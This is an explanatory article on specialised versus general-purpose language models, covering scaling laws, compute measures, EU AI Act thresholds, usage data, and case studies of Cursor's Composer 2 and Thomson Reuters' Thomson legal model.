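# Specialised and General-Purpose Language Models, and the Race to Build the Largest

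## What specialised and general models are, and how their size is measured

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Some organisations build or buy specialised, or domain-specific, models for a single field such as medicine, law, finance or programming. Others rely on a general-purpose model, which learns from broad data and handles many kinds of task. A few companies, called frontier developers, train general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of the day. They have competed for years to release larger models, and people disagree about how that competition affects safety.

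### How training works

A developer first splits text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The model is a very long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. Given a stretch of text, it calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, and training compares those probabilities with the token that did. The penalty, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that token, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6. An algorithm then works out whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the loss, and shifts it slightly in that direction.

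Over hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, because these help it predict the text. The loss falls at a predictable rate as models, data and computing grow. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) measured this relationship, which is known as a scaling law.

This first and longest phase, called pretraining, produces a base model. A base model continues text, which is different from answering questions well. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and on scored tasks before releasing it to users.

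### Where specialisation comes in

The most thorough way to specialise a model is to pretrain it from scratch on one field's data. The developer then controls everything, including the token vocabulary, but has to pay for the whole training run, and the model must learn ordinary language from the same narrow set of documents.

Continued pretraining avoids most of that cost. It starts from an existing base model and continues next-token prediction on large amounts of text from the field. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download, let firms that could never afford the original pretraining run use this method. Cursor, which makes a code editor, used it to build its programming model Composer 2 from the open-weight Kimi K2.5.

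Fine-tuning is shorter and uses selected examples, such as a few thousand radiology reports paired with good summaries. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, puts the usual number at thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples per task. It also warns that a model tuned on narrow examples can learn to rely on their accidental features and then do badly on cases that look different.

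In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, the attempt is scored, and training makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. The score can come from automatic tests for code or from a known answer for mathematics. The method suits fields where attempts are easy to check, which is one reason it has worked well for programming. Training in one field can also improve performance in another. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 this way on image tasks, the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a text-only test of general knowledge, rose from 84.7% to 86.4%, according to the technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026).

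Retrieval does not change a model's parameters. When a user asks a question, software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the best passages along with the question. A hospital can replace an outdated guideline in the collection in an afternoon, whereas removing the old one from a model's parameters would take more training. The search is the weak point, because a model given the wrong passage may answer confidently from it.

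The text in a model's prompt can matter as much as some kinds of training. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on quiz questions from TriviaQA, first with only an instruction and then with worked examples in the prompt. Accuracy rose from 64.3% to 71.2% without any change to the model's parameters.

Developers combine these methods. To build a medical system, they might take a general base model, continue pretraining it on journals, fine-tune it on doctors' answers and have it retrieve text from current guidelines.

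### Models and products

Vendors use the label "legal AI" both for models that have had further training on case law and for general-purpose models with a legal database, a page of instructions and a well-designed interface. Only the first kind is a specialised model, because training has adjusted its parameters for the field. A specialised product is software built around a model, which may itself be entirely general.

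The software a model runs in has a large effect on its test results. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists two scores for Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, a test in which models repair faults in real software. Cursor's researchers measured 65.1% using their own tools, while Moonshot had reported 73.0% with its own set-up. The difference of almost eight points is about as large as many of the gaps that people cite as proof that one model beats another.

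If a legal product with a database outperforms a chatbot without one, the result does not show whether legal training helped, because the database may account for the whole difference. A fair test of specialisation gives both models the same documents, tools and instructions, so that only their parameters differ. Published comparisons often skip this step, so it is worth checking for before believing them.

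### Three meanings of "largest"

People who call a model the largest may mean its total parameters, active parameters or training compute. These measures used to rise together, but they no longer do.

A model's total parameter count is the number of adjustable values it contains. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and uses all of them to process each token, so engineers call it a dense model.

Most very large open-weight models now use a different design, the mixture of experts. At many points in its calculation, the model has a set of parallel blocks called experts. A small component called a router scores the experts for each token and sends the token through only a few of them. The parameters a token passes through are called active parameters. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters in total, but only 32 billion are active because each token uses eight of the 384 experts. Despite the name,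 a mixture-of-experts model is usually a general-purpose model. The router learns its choices token by token during training, and there is no reason to expect one expert for law and another for medicine.

This design lets a developer raise a model's total parameter count without changing the amount of computation per token. One example is A.X K2, a model from a South Korean government programme. Its developers increased the number of experts from 192 to 256, which raised the total to 688 billion parameters, but the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the active count as 33 billion both before and after.

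Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that went into training, and there is a handy approximation for it:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six is roughly the number of operations that training requires per active parameter for each token. The forward pass takes two, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many, adding four. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, so its total is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³ operations. Brown and colleagues used the more exact figure of 174.6 billion parameters and arrived at 3.14 × 10²³.

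Running a finished model needs only the forward pass, so each token takes about 2 floating-point operations per active parameter. The table applies both rules to GPT-3 and Kimi K2.5. The token count for Kimi K2.5 combines the roughly 15 trillion tokens used to train its predecessor, Kimi K2, with the roughly 15 trillion that Moonshot trained it on afterwards.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | Kimi K2.5 (2026) |
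| --- | --- | --- |
| Total parameters | 175 billion | 1.04 trillion |
| Active parameters | 175 billion | 32 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | about 30 trillion |
| Training compute, in operations | 3.15 × 10²³ | about 5.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Operations per token when running | 350 billion | 64 billion |

Kimi K2.5 has about six times as many total parameters as GPT-3 and used about eighteen times as much training compute, not counting the reinforcement learning that followed. Yet it does less than a fifth as much arithmetic as GPT-3 for each token it reads or writes, so it can be cheaper to run.

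Using only some of the experts for each token reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required. The next token might need any of the experts, so all 1.04 trillion parameters have to be kept in memory. At two bytes each, they take up about two terabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for GPT-3. A service with thousands of simultaneous users shares that memory among them and benefits from the lighter arithmetic. For a small clinic that wants a private copy in its own building, the memory requirement matters more than the savings in arithmetic.

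The approximation also ignores the computation needed to relate each token to the ones before it. Kaplan and colleagues found this safe as long as the model's internal width is well above one twelfth of the length of the text in tokens. GPT-3 easily meets this condition, with a width of 12,288 and a maximum text length of 2,048 tokens. A.X K2 has a width of 7,168 and accepts about 128,000 tokens, so the approximation underestimates the computation for very long documents. It is more accurate for training. Moonshot, for example, ran the main stage for Kimi K2.5 on sequences of only 4,096 tokens.

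Regulators measure a model's size by its training compute. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its provider takes on extra duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for classifying a model as general-purpose, if it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model's capabilities can override this threshold. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if it took 10²⁴ operations to train, so a model can be large and still be narrow in the legal sense.

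The choice between active and total parameters matters legally here. With active parameters, the pretraining compute of Kimi K2.5 is just under 60% of the 10²⁵ threshold. Using total parameters by mistake would give about 1.9 × 10²⁶, far above the threshold. The Commission's version of the formula does use total parameters, but it is offered only for dense models, where the two counts are equal.

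Training a small model can also use a lot of compute. One of the Commission's worked examples has just 600 million parameters, about 1/290 as many as GPT-3, but training it on 36 trillion tokens used 1.3 × 10²³ operations, about 40% of GPT-3's total. The Commission itself calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capability, but developers can at least estimate it. Outsiders often cannot, because the leading commercial developers rarely publish parameter counts or training compute, and many claims about which model is largest are guesses.

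### What a safety review contains

Frontier developers normally put a model through a safety review before releasing it, with testing, some outside evaluation and a sign-off. The developer's own staff do most of the work. They list the ways the model could cause serious harm, then test whether it has the abilities those harms would require, such as giving real help with a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network unaided. Other tests check how the model behaves, for instance whether it deceives its users or exceeds its instructions. Specialists known as red-teamers write prompts designed to get around the model's safeguards. Outside firms and government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, also test some models before release. Senior people at the company then weigh the results, usually against a published framework that sets out which findings call for stronger safeguards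 or a delay.

The GPT-3 paper contains an early example of such a test. OpenAI recruited 718 people and, after excluding 97, asked the rest to distinguish news articles written by its models from articles written by human journalists. People did worse as the models got larger. In 2020, results of this kind appeared in the appendices and broader-impact pages of a research paper. Today a developer reports them in a system card, a document it writes to describe a model's safety tests and known risks. The developer decides how much detail to include.

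Testers can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but it is harder to show that it isn't, because they may have missed the right prompt or run out of time. Extra weeks of testing therefore have some value even when the first weeks turned up nothing. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes how developers also layer safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that one failure does less damage.

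Much of this is voluntary, but in the EU, providers of models in the systemic-risk class must evaluate them, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattack. The Commission can impose fines from 2 August 2026, according to its guidelines, which also describe outside evaluators as a new profession whose methods may be inconsistent at first.

### The two disputes

One dispute is over whether to specialise at all. Supporters of general models argue that a large enough model learns every field through its general training, and that each new release outperforms whatever a hospital or bank spent the previous year building. Supporters of specialised models say that a smaller model with the right training can do a field's work equally well for less money, on machines its owner controls. Much of this disagreement can be tested by measurement, but the measurements depend heavily on distinguishing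 models from products.

The other dispute is about how the race to build the largest general models affects safety. On one view, a developer that spends an extra month on review falls behind a rival that does not, so competition reduces testing and makes companies reluctant to share what they learn about risks. On the opposing view, customers, insurers and regulators punish unsafe products, which gives competitors a reason to test well and agree on common standards. The first dispute affects the stakes of the second, because the more work smaller specialised models can take over, the less developers gain from building the largest general one.

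## The case for building one large general model

Supporters of a single large general model start from a regularity in how language models learn. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of very different sizes, from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and measured each one's loss on text kept out of its training. On logarithmic axes the results lie close to a straight line, which means that loss is a power of model size:

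L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Here N is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and token positions, and the formula applies when the model has plenty of data. Increasing N tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or 0.84, a drop of about 16%. At 1.5 billion parameters the formula gives a loss of 2.30, which corresponds to a probability of 10% on the right token. At 15 billion it gives a loss of 1.93, which corresponds to a probability of about 14.5%.

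The curves for data and compute had the same shape, with exponents of 0.095 and 0.050. Design details mattered much less. Changing the ratio of a model's width to its depth by a factor of 40 affected the loss only slightly.

A developer can usually afford to train a model of record size only once, so forecasting its performance is valuable. A scaling law lets researchers estimate the model's loss in advance by training a series of cheap small models and extrapolating from their results. Kaplan and colleagues also concluded that "big models may be more important than big data." With ten times the compute, they recommended making the model about five times larger and using only about twice as much data.

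Brown and colleagues cited this trend as one reason for training GPT-3. The largest language models had grown from 100 million parameters to 17 billion, with better results at each step, and the team guessed that the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt would improve in the same way. They trained eight models, from 125 million parameters to 175 billion, and found that the benefit of adding examples generally grew with size. On TriviaQA, the largest model did better with examples in its prompt than any fine-tuned model that also answered without looking anything up. It still did poorly on some tests of reading comprehension and of whether one sentence follows from another.

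Before GPT-3, a company that wanted software to sort complaints or summarise contracts needed a labelled dataset for each task. GPT-3 showed that a large enough general model could sometimes do a new task without the expense of a labelled dataset, working as people do from a sentence of instruction or a couple of examples.

The obvious objection is diminishing returns, which Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged. By their formula, halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters. In response, they suggested that a smooth fall in loss might hide abrupt gains in what a model can do, but they had not tested this.

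### Gopher, Chinchilla and the balance between size and data

DeepMind's Gopher, which *Scaling Language Models* (2021) introduced, had 280 billion parameters but trained on only 300 billion tokens, the same number as the much smaller GPT-3. A few months later another DeepMind team checked whether this was a sensible way to spend the compute. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted the loss to the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D together:

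L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters (N), and the third is the extra loss from training on too few tokens (D). Training compute for a dense model is about 6ND, so on a fixed budget a developer can shrink one of these terms only by letting the other grow. The best balance comes from raising N and D in equal proportion, so a developer with ten times the compute should use roughly 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the tokens.

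Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of their disagreement with the 2020 advice to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers lower it gradually during a run, and the small steps at the end improve the model. The 2020 study used one schedule for every run, so the loss measured partway through a run was worse than if the run had been planned to stop there. Many of its models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the best trade-off shifts somewhat as models grow.

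The 2022 paper had a flaw of its own. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 data points from one of its charts and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding in the published numbers made the fit worse. The original fit implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the new one implies about 20, in line with the paper's two other methods. The corrected formula is:

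L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2,085.43 / D^0.3658

To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with a quarter of Gopher's parameters, on more than four times as much data. The table shows the corrected formula applied to both models, along with their results on two tests. MMLU is a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and BIG-bench is a collection of varied tasks, 62 of which the team used.

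| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Training compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.050 | 0.082 |
| Extra loss from limited data | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted total loss | 2.000 | 1.974 |
| MMLU | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| Operations per token when running | 560 billion | 140 billion |

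The approximation puts Chinchilla's compute somewhat higher than Gopher's, but Hoffmann and colleagues treat the two as equal. Most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from a shortage of data, which Chinchilla addressed with fewer parameters and more training data. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and needed a quarter as much arithmetic to run. Some of the gain may have come from its newer training algorithm and slightly different mix of text.

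This result weakened the case for pursuing size for its own sake. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that "the race to train larger and larger models" was producing models that performed well below what the same compute could achieve. They thought a trillion-parameter model was unlikely to be the best choice for any training budget under 10²⁶ operations. Chinchilla was as general as Gopher, so the case for a general model survived, but it became a case for using more compute and more data rather than only adding parameters.

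Even 20 tokens per parameter is too few for a developer who also counts the compute needed to run the model. Kaplan and colleagues had already calculated that a model with 60% of the ideal size needs only about 20% more training compute to reach the same loss. The smaller model then needs less compute each time it is used. Developers have since raised the ratio much further. Kimi K2.5 had about 940 training tokens for each active parameter, although the figure of 20 comes from dense models and does not apply exactly to a mixture of experts.

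Diminishing returns look more severe in the corrected formula than in the 2020 one, because nothing reduces E. Ten times Chinchilla's compute, split equally between model size and data, would lower the predicted loss from 1.97 to 1.92, or less than 3%. Developers were willing to pay for that, perhaps because a small fall in loss can accompany a large gain in benchmark scores. In the table, the predicted loss falls by only 1.3% from Gopher to Chinchilla, but the MMLU score rises by 7.6 points.

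### What reinforcement learning changed

Over the next few years developers found another productive use for compute. They applied reinforcement learning to problems with checkable answers, and the resulting "reasoning models" learned to write out long working before answering. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. The change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models.

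OpenAI's models show how much reinforcement learning could add. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149 (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either but scored only 137, according to *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese summary of figures from Anthropic. Better pretraining improved the score, but by less than reinforcement learning did.

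Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, acknowledges in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that among open-weight reasoning models with equally good base models, capability still rose about 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%.

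Evidence from OpenAI, however, counts against the idea that returns from pretraining had ended. In November 2026 the company published the losses of 13 models on a sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. This doesn't establish that bigger models were responsible, since better data or training methods also lower loss. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train, and many took far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report.

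OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the many techniques in modern AI are mostly "harnessing the intelligence" of one predictor trained on a very large body of data. On that view, a developer should build the best general predictor it can, then use reinforcement learning to get useful work from it. A specialist can accept this and still apply reinforcement learning to another developer's open-weight base model, as Cursor did for programming.

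### Skills that carry over between fields

If improvements in a general model carry over to every field, a hospital benefits from work that wasn't aimed at hospitals. Kaplan and colleagues found early evidence that improvements do carry over. They trained models on web pages and tested them on books, Wikipedia and other text. As the models grew, their loss on the other text fell in step with their loss on web pages, but stayed higher by a roughly constant amount. An advocate of specialised models would point to this gap, which remains as models grow and which training on the field's own text might close.

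The benefits of size are also uneven. *Scaling Language Models* reports that, across 152 tasks, the gains were largest in areas such as reading comprehension and fact-checking, and smaller in logic and mathematics. But training on one kind of problem can help with another. For example, training Kimi K2.5 on image tasks raised its score on a text-only test.

Real jobs seldom stay within one field. Brown and colleagues gave the example of a person who does some addition in the middle of a long conversation. *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a financial assistant has to follow instructions it has not met before, that a medical answer takes ordinary reading comprehension, and that a legal answer depends on general reasoning before it reaches any point of law.

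Narrow training can damage these abilities. Li and colleagues specialised models in finance, medicine and law, then tested them both in their field and on general tasks. Models trained with their method kept much of the improvement in the field that direct fine-tuning gives, and scored about five points higher on the general tests than directly fine-tuned models. A careful developer can therefore avoid a good part of the damage.

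### One training bill for many customers

A general model spreads the cost of training over many customers. Training a dense model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and processing each token afterwards takes about 2N, so use takes more operations in total than training once customers have processed more than 3D tokens. For Chinchilla, that threshold is 4.2 trillion tokens. If a hospital group trained such a model for itself and processed 42 billion tokens, training would take 100 times as many operations as use. For a developer whose customers processed 420 trillion tokens, the ratio would be reversed. Hoffmann and colleagues make the same point about the energy used in training, which is spread over the model's working life.

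This is a strong argument against training a specialised model from scratch, but a much weaker one against continued pretraining or fine-tuning, because someone else has already paid for most of the training.

Users of a general model also pay for abilities they may not need. An insurer that only wants claims sorted still runs every token through a model that can write poetry and explain chemistry. A mixture of experts reduces the arithmetic, but not the memory that the insurer or its supplier has to pay for. Supporters of general models answer that the breadth helps with unusual claims, such as one with a foreign medical report attached. That is plausible for varied work, but much less so for millions of near-identical forms.

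### Absorbing the specialists

The best-known argument from history is *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) holds that over 70 years of AI research, "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Building researchers' own knowledge of a subject into a system helps at first, but then progress levels off, and a simpler method that can use more computing power overtakes the system. In chess, a program using massive search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go followed the same course 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

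*A Generalist Agent*, a 2022 paper by DeepMind researchers, later applied the bitter lesson to models. It says that generic models have "tended to overtake more specialized domain-specific approaches, eventually", as quoted in the encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson*.

That step goes beyond the original essay. Sutton was comparing methods, and one of his examples, the program that beat Kasparov, could only play chess. A legal model trained on millions of judgments also relies on learning and computation rather than rules written by lawyers. Sutton made a strong case against hand-built expertise but said little about whether one model should serve every field.

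Measurements of continued pretraining give more direct support. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, carried out more than 450 training runs, first on general web text and then on a second stage that included code or mathematics. Their formula for the final loss is:

L = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

D₁ is the number of tokens in the first stage and D₂ the number in the second. A longer first stage gives the second a better starting point, but it also weakens the exponent on D₂, so each extra token of specialist text improves the model less. Specialists therefore have less to add by this route as general developers train their base models for longer. The models were small, however, with many starting from only 100 million parameters. Under the formula, training from scratch also sometimes works better than reusing a heavily trained base,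 and a specialist with enough text and money could do so.

Some developers have replaced their own specialised models with general ones. OpenAI's original Codex, released in 2021, was a version of GPT-3 further trained on code. In March 2023 the company withdrew it from general use and directed programmers to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a general chat model. DeepSeek merged its chat and coding models into DeepSeek-V2.5 in September 2024. These decisions show that the developers no longer thought separate models worth maintaining, though the reason may have been upkeep as much as quality. Other firms can still specialise, as Cursor did when it released Composer 2, a programming model, three years after OpenAI withdrew Codex.

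## The case for building specialised models

Companies that build specialised models usually start from another developer's open-weight model, because training one from scratch costs too much. The legal-software company Harvey, the insurer Travelers and the marketing-software company Optimizely have recently released models further trained for their own fields, according to Forrester's *The market is finally making fine-tuned models happen*.

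A few years ago, specialised models were harder to justify. The speaker in *Building Frontier AI at the Application Layer*, a Sequoia Capital podcast about Harvey, recalls that the next general model quickly matched any gain from further training. The speaker says strong open-weight models such as Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 have changed this, at least for a company with one specific task.

### Why organisations want their own models

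Companies most often build specialised models to save money. They report large savings, but many of the figures are second-hand. The law firm CMS, summarising a Financial Times article, describes a legal version of the open-weight model Kimi 2.6 that matched a frontier model at an eleventh of the cost. It also describes a hedge fund's model that made almost 30% fewer errors than frontier models at a fourteenth of the cost. CMS takes the first figure to mean the cost of training, so a buyer can infer little from it about the price per query.

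A specialised model can also respond faster, because it has already learned material that a general-purpose model would have to look up. The business-software company C3 AI has an internal programming system that does not appear in public training data. Models given documents about the system through retrieval passed only 11% of the company's coding tests. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) reports that frontier models with agents and tools passed around 60% but took roughly two minutes to respond.

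Building a specialised model can also give an organisation more control. Data-protection law, professional secrecy or a client's contract may stop a hospital or law firm from sending records to an outside server. A supplier can also change or withdraw a model, as OpenAI did with Codex, or suffer an outage. A firm that runs its own copy avoids these problems, but it must handle its own breakdowns.

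A company's model supplier may also be its competitor. Cursor offers its customers models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which both sell their own programming tools. According to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026), one attraction of open-weight models is that companies can be more confident their data isn't being used to train a product that might compete with them.

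The case for building a specialised model has to rest on better or cheaper work in its field. Privacy, stability and independence are reasons to run an open-weight model, but a firm can have them without training the model further. Most of the evidence that specialised models do better or cheaper work comes from companies that have built such models and often sell them, so it needs more checking than independent usage data.

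### What usage data show

Software developers send requests to many companies' models through Vercel's gateway, so Vercel can compare the tokens those models process with the money developers spend on them. The table shows open-weight models' share of each in the summer of 2026.

| Month | Share of tokens | Share of spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June | 29% | just under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
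| August | 56% | 14% |

The June figures come from Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index July 2026* (2026), and July's spending share comes from Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls*. The remaining figures come from Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026). The share of tokens rose from below 10% in December 2025 to more than 70% by October, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026).

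Vaughan-Nichols compared prices using the August figures. Closed-weight models accounted for 86% of spending and 44% of tokens, and open-weight models for 14% and 56%, so a closed-weight token cost about 7.8 times as much on average. The price gap is smaller between models of similar quality. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open model three points behind the closed leader on a combined benchmark index, at 60% of the price. The average gap is wider partly because, as Vercel observed in June, customers send high-volume work to cheap models and keep high-risk work on frontier ones.

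Vercel's customers are developers who can switch models easily, and other businesses are moving to open-weight models more slowly. Fortune reports that among customers of Ramp, which tracks business spending, 6.1% of those paying for AI in July used a platform that serves open-weight models, up from 4.5% in January.

These figures are good evidence that price matters and that open-weight models are good enough for a lot of work. They are much weaker evidence about specialisation, because they don't distinguish unmodified general models from those that companies have retrained for their fields.

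### How Cursor built Composer 2

Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026. The model works as an agent inside Cursor's code editor, where it reads and edits files, runs commands and searches the code until it has dealt with a programmer's request.

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes how the team chose Kimi K2.5 as the base model. They compared candidates on coding knowledge, on keeping track of changing state and on perplexity on Cursor's own code. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average loss, and a lower figure means the model predicts the code better. They also considered how efficiently each candidate would run.

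The team then continued pretraining the model on a large collection of text, most of it code. They used most of the compute on sequences of 32,000 tokens, followed by a shorter period of training on sequences of up to 256,000 so that the model could handle large projects. They finished this stage with a short round of fine-tuning on coding tasks.

To check that this stage was worthwhile, the team ran a smaller experiment on a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. They gave three copies different amounts of continued pretraining, then put each through the same reinforcement learning. The copies with lower loss then earned higher rewards. Adding knowledge of code first therefore made the later training more productive, at least on the smaller model.

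The reinforcement learning took place in a close copy of the product, with the same tools as customers' versions. The reward depended on whether the code worked, how concise it was and whether it followed good engineering practice. The team adjusted the rewards when unwanted behaviour appeared, as when the model began leaving long stretches of its reasoning in code comments.

They wanted quick answers to easy requests without discouraging long work on hard ones, so they subtracted a penalty for effort from the reward:

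C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x combines the tokens, tool calls and turns that an attempt used, and k and q set the shape of the curve. For example, if k = 1 and q = 0.5, the first 3 units of effort add 2 points to the penalty, the next 5 add another 2, and the next 7 add 2 more. The penalty therefore discourages wasted effort on small tasks while adding little for an extra step in a long one.

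The table compares the result with its base and with two frontier models of the time.

| | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Composer 2 | 61.3% | 73.7% | 61.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0% | 65.1% | 47.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2% | 75.8% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9% | 76.8% | 66.5% |

Cursor measured all of these scores with its own tools, except the Opus score on Terminal-Bench, which comes from a public leaderboard. Composer 2 gained most on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its engineers' real work. The typical task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public tests, and has much shorter instructions. That makes the test more realistic for Cursor's customers. But the company wrote the test and trained the model in the same environment, so the 25-point gain may not carry over to other tools.

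Composer 2's results are more modest on the public tests. Moonshot reports a score of 73.0% for Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, only 0.7 points below Composer 2. On Terminal-Bench, it reports 50.8%, almost 11 points below Composer 2. OpenAI reports 75.1% for GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench, well ahead of Composer 2.

Cursor's stronger claim is about cost. On CursorBench, Composer 2 was nearly as accurate as the best models, but cost about as much per task as smaller general models or larger ones set to low effort. This compares what Cursor pays to run its own model with the prices other developers charge, so part of the saving is probably those developers' profit margin. Cursor still saves that money, but the comparison doesn't show that a specialised model needs less computing than a general one of equal quality.

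### How Thomson Reuters built Thomson

Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, started with easier methods. It used commercial models and LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. According to Lorica, the models improved at the tasks the company cared about but got worse at others.

In August 2024 Thomson Reuters bought Safe Sign Technologies, a start-up with no revenue whose team later built the company's own model, Thomson. Safe Sign's founder, Kardos-Nyheim (2026), writes in *How we built Thomson* that customers were asking how much they were agreeing to depend "on someone else's architecture and pricing", and what would happen if no supplier planned to build the ability they needed most.

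The larger version of Thomson starts from Alibaba's Qwen3.5, a mixture of experts with 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe four stages of further training. They first adjusted the model's values, using a publicly developed set of principles, and then continued pretraining it on the company's material. Next, they trained it on pairs of answers to make the better answer more likely. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, including practice with legal research tools.

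At each stage, the team mixed in general material to help the model retain its old skills, and tracked those skills on a reduced set of public tests. The final training run cost less than $450,000, but that was only about 1% of the price of building the model. The whole project cost about $40 million, including staff, experts and earlier experiments.

The next table shows how Thomson compares with its base and with Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest general model overall in the team's tests.

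| | Thomson | Qwen3.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All tests, average | 78.5% | 73.0% | 79.5% |
| Legal, average | 78.4% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Tax, average | 85.1% | 81.9% | 86.3% |
| Legal research | 88.9% | 87.3% | 90.8% |
| Following instructions | 91.4% | 85.6% | 86.1% |
| Coding | 39.9% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

Further training raised the legal average by five points and brought Thomson level with a much more expensive general model. Chen and colleagues describe coding as the only area of mild forgetting, but in their results, factuality also fell from 76.2% to 73.7% and robustness from 66.7% to 60.3%.

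The company's most striking result comes from its own test of research reports, in which the citations supported 83% of Thomson's claims, against 65% and 68% for two frontier models. But Kardos-Nyheim explains that Thomson was searching Westlaw and another of the company's legal databases, while the other models had only the open web. The databases could account for much of the difference.

LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson, Its Own Proprietary LLM* (2026) describes a fairer comparison, in which the company tested Thomson, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 once with web content and once with Thomson Reuters content. With web content alone, Thomson was "certainly not the leader yet", according to the company's head of evaluations. With Thomson Reuters content, it beat both other models. This supports the idea that practice with particular tools helps a model use them. However, the comparison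 did not include Opus 4.8, which scored higher than Thomson on legal research in the technical report.

Thomson Reuters uses its specialised model, Thomson, alongside general models. According to Lorica, Thomson handles about 5 to 10% of the work that models do in CoCounsel, the company's legal assistant, mainly reviewing large batches of documents. Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's models still do much of the rest.

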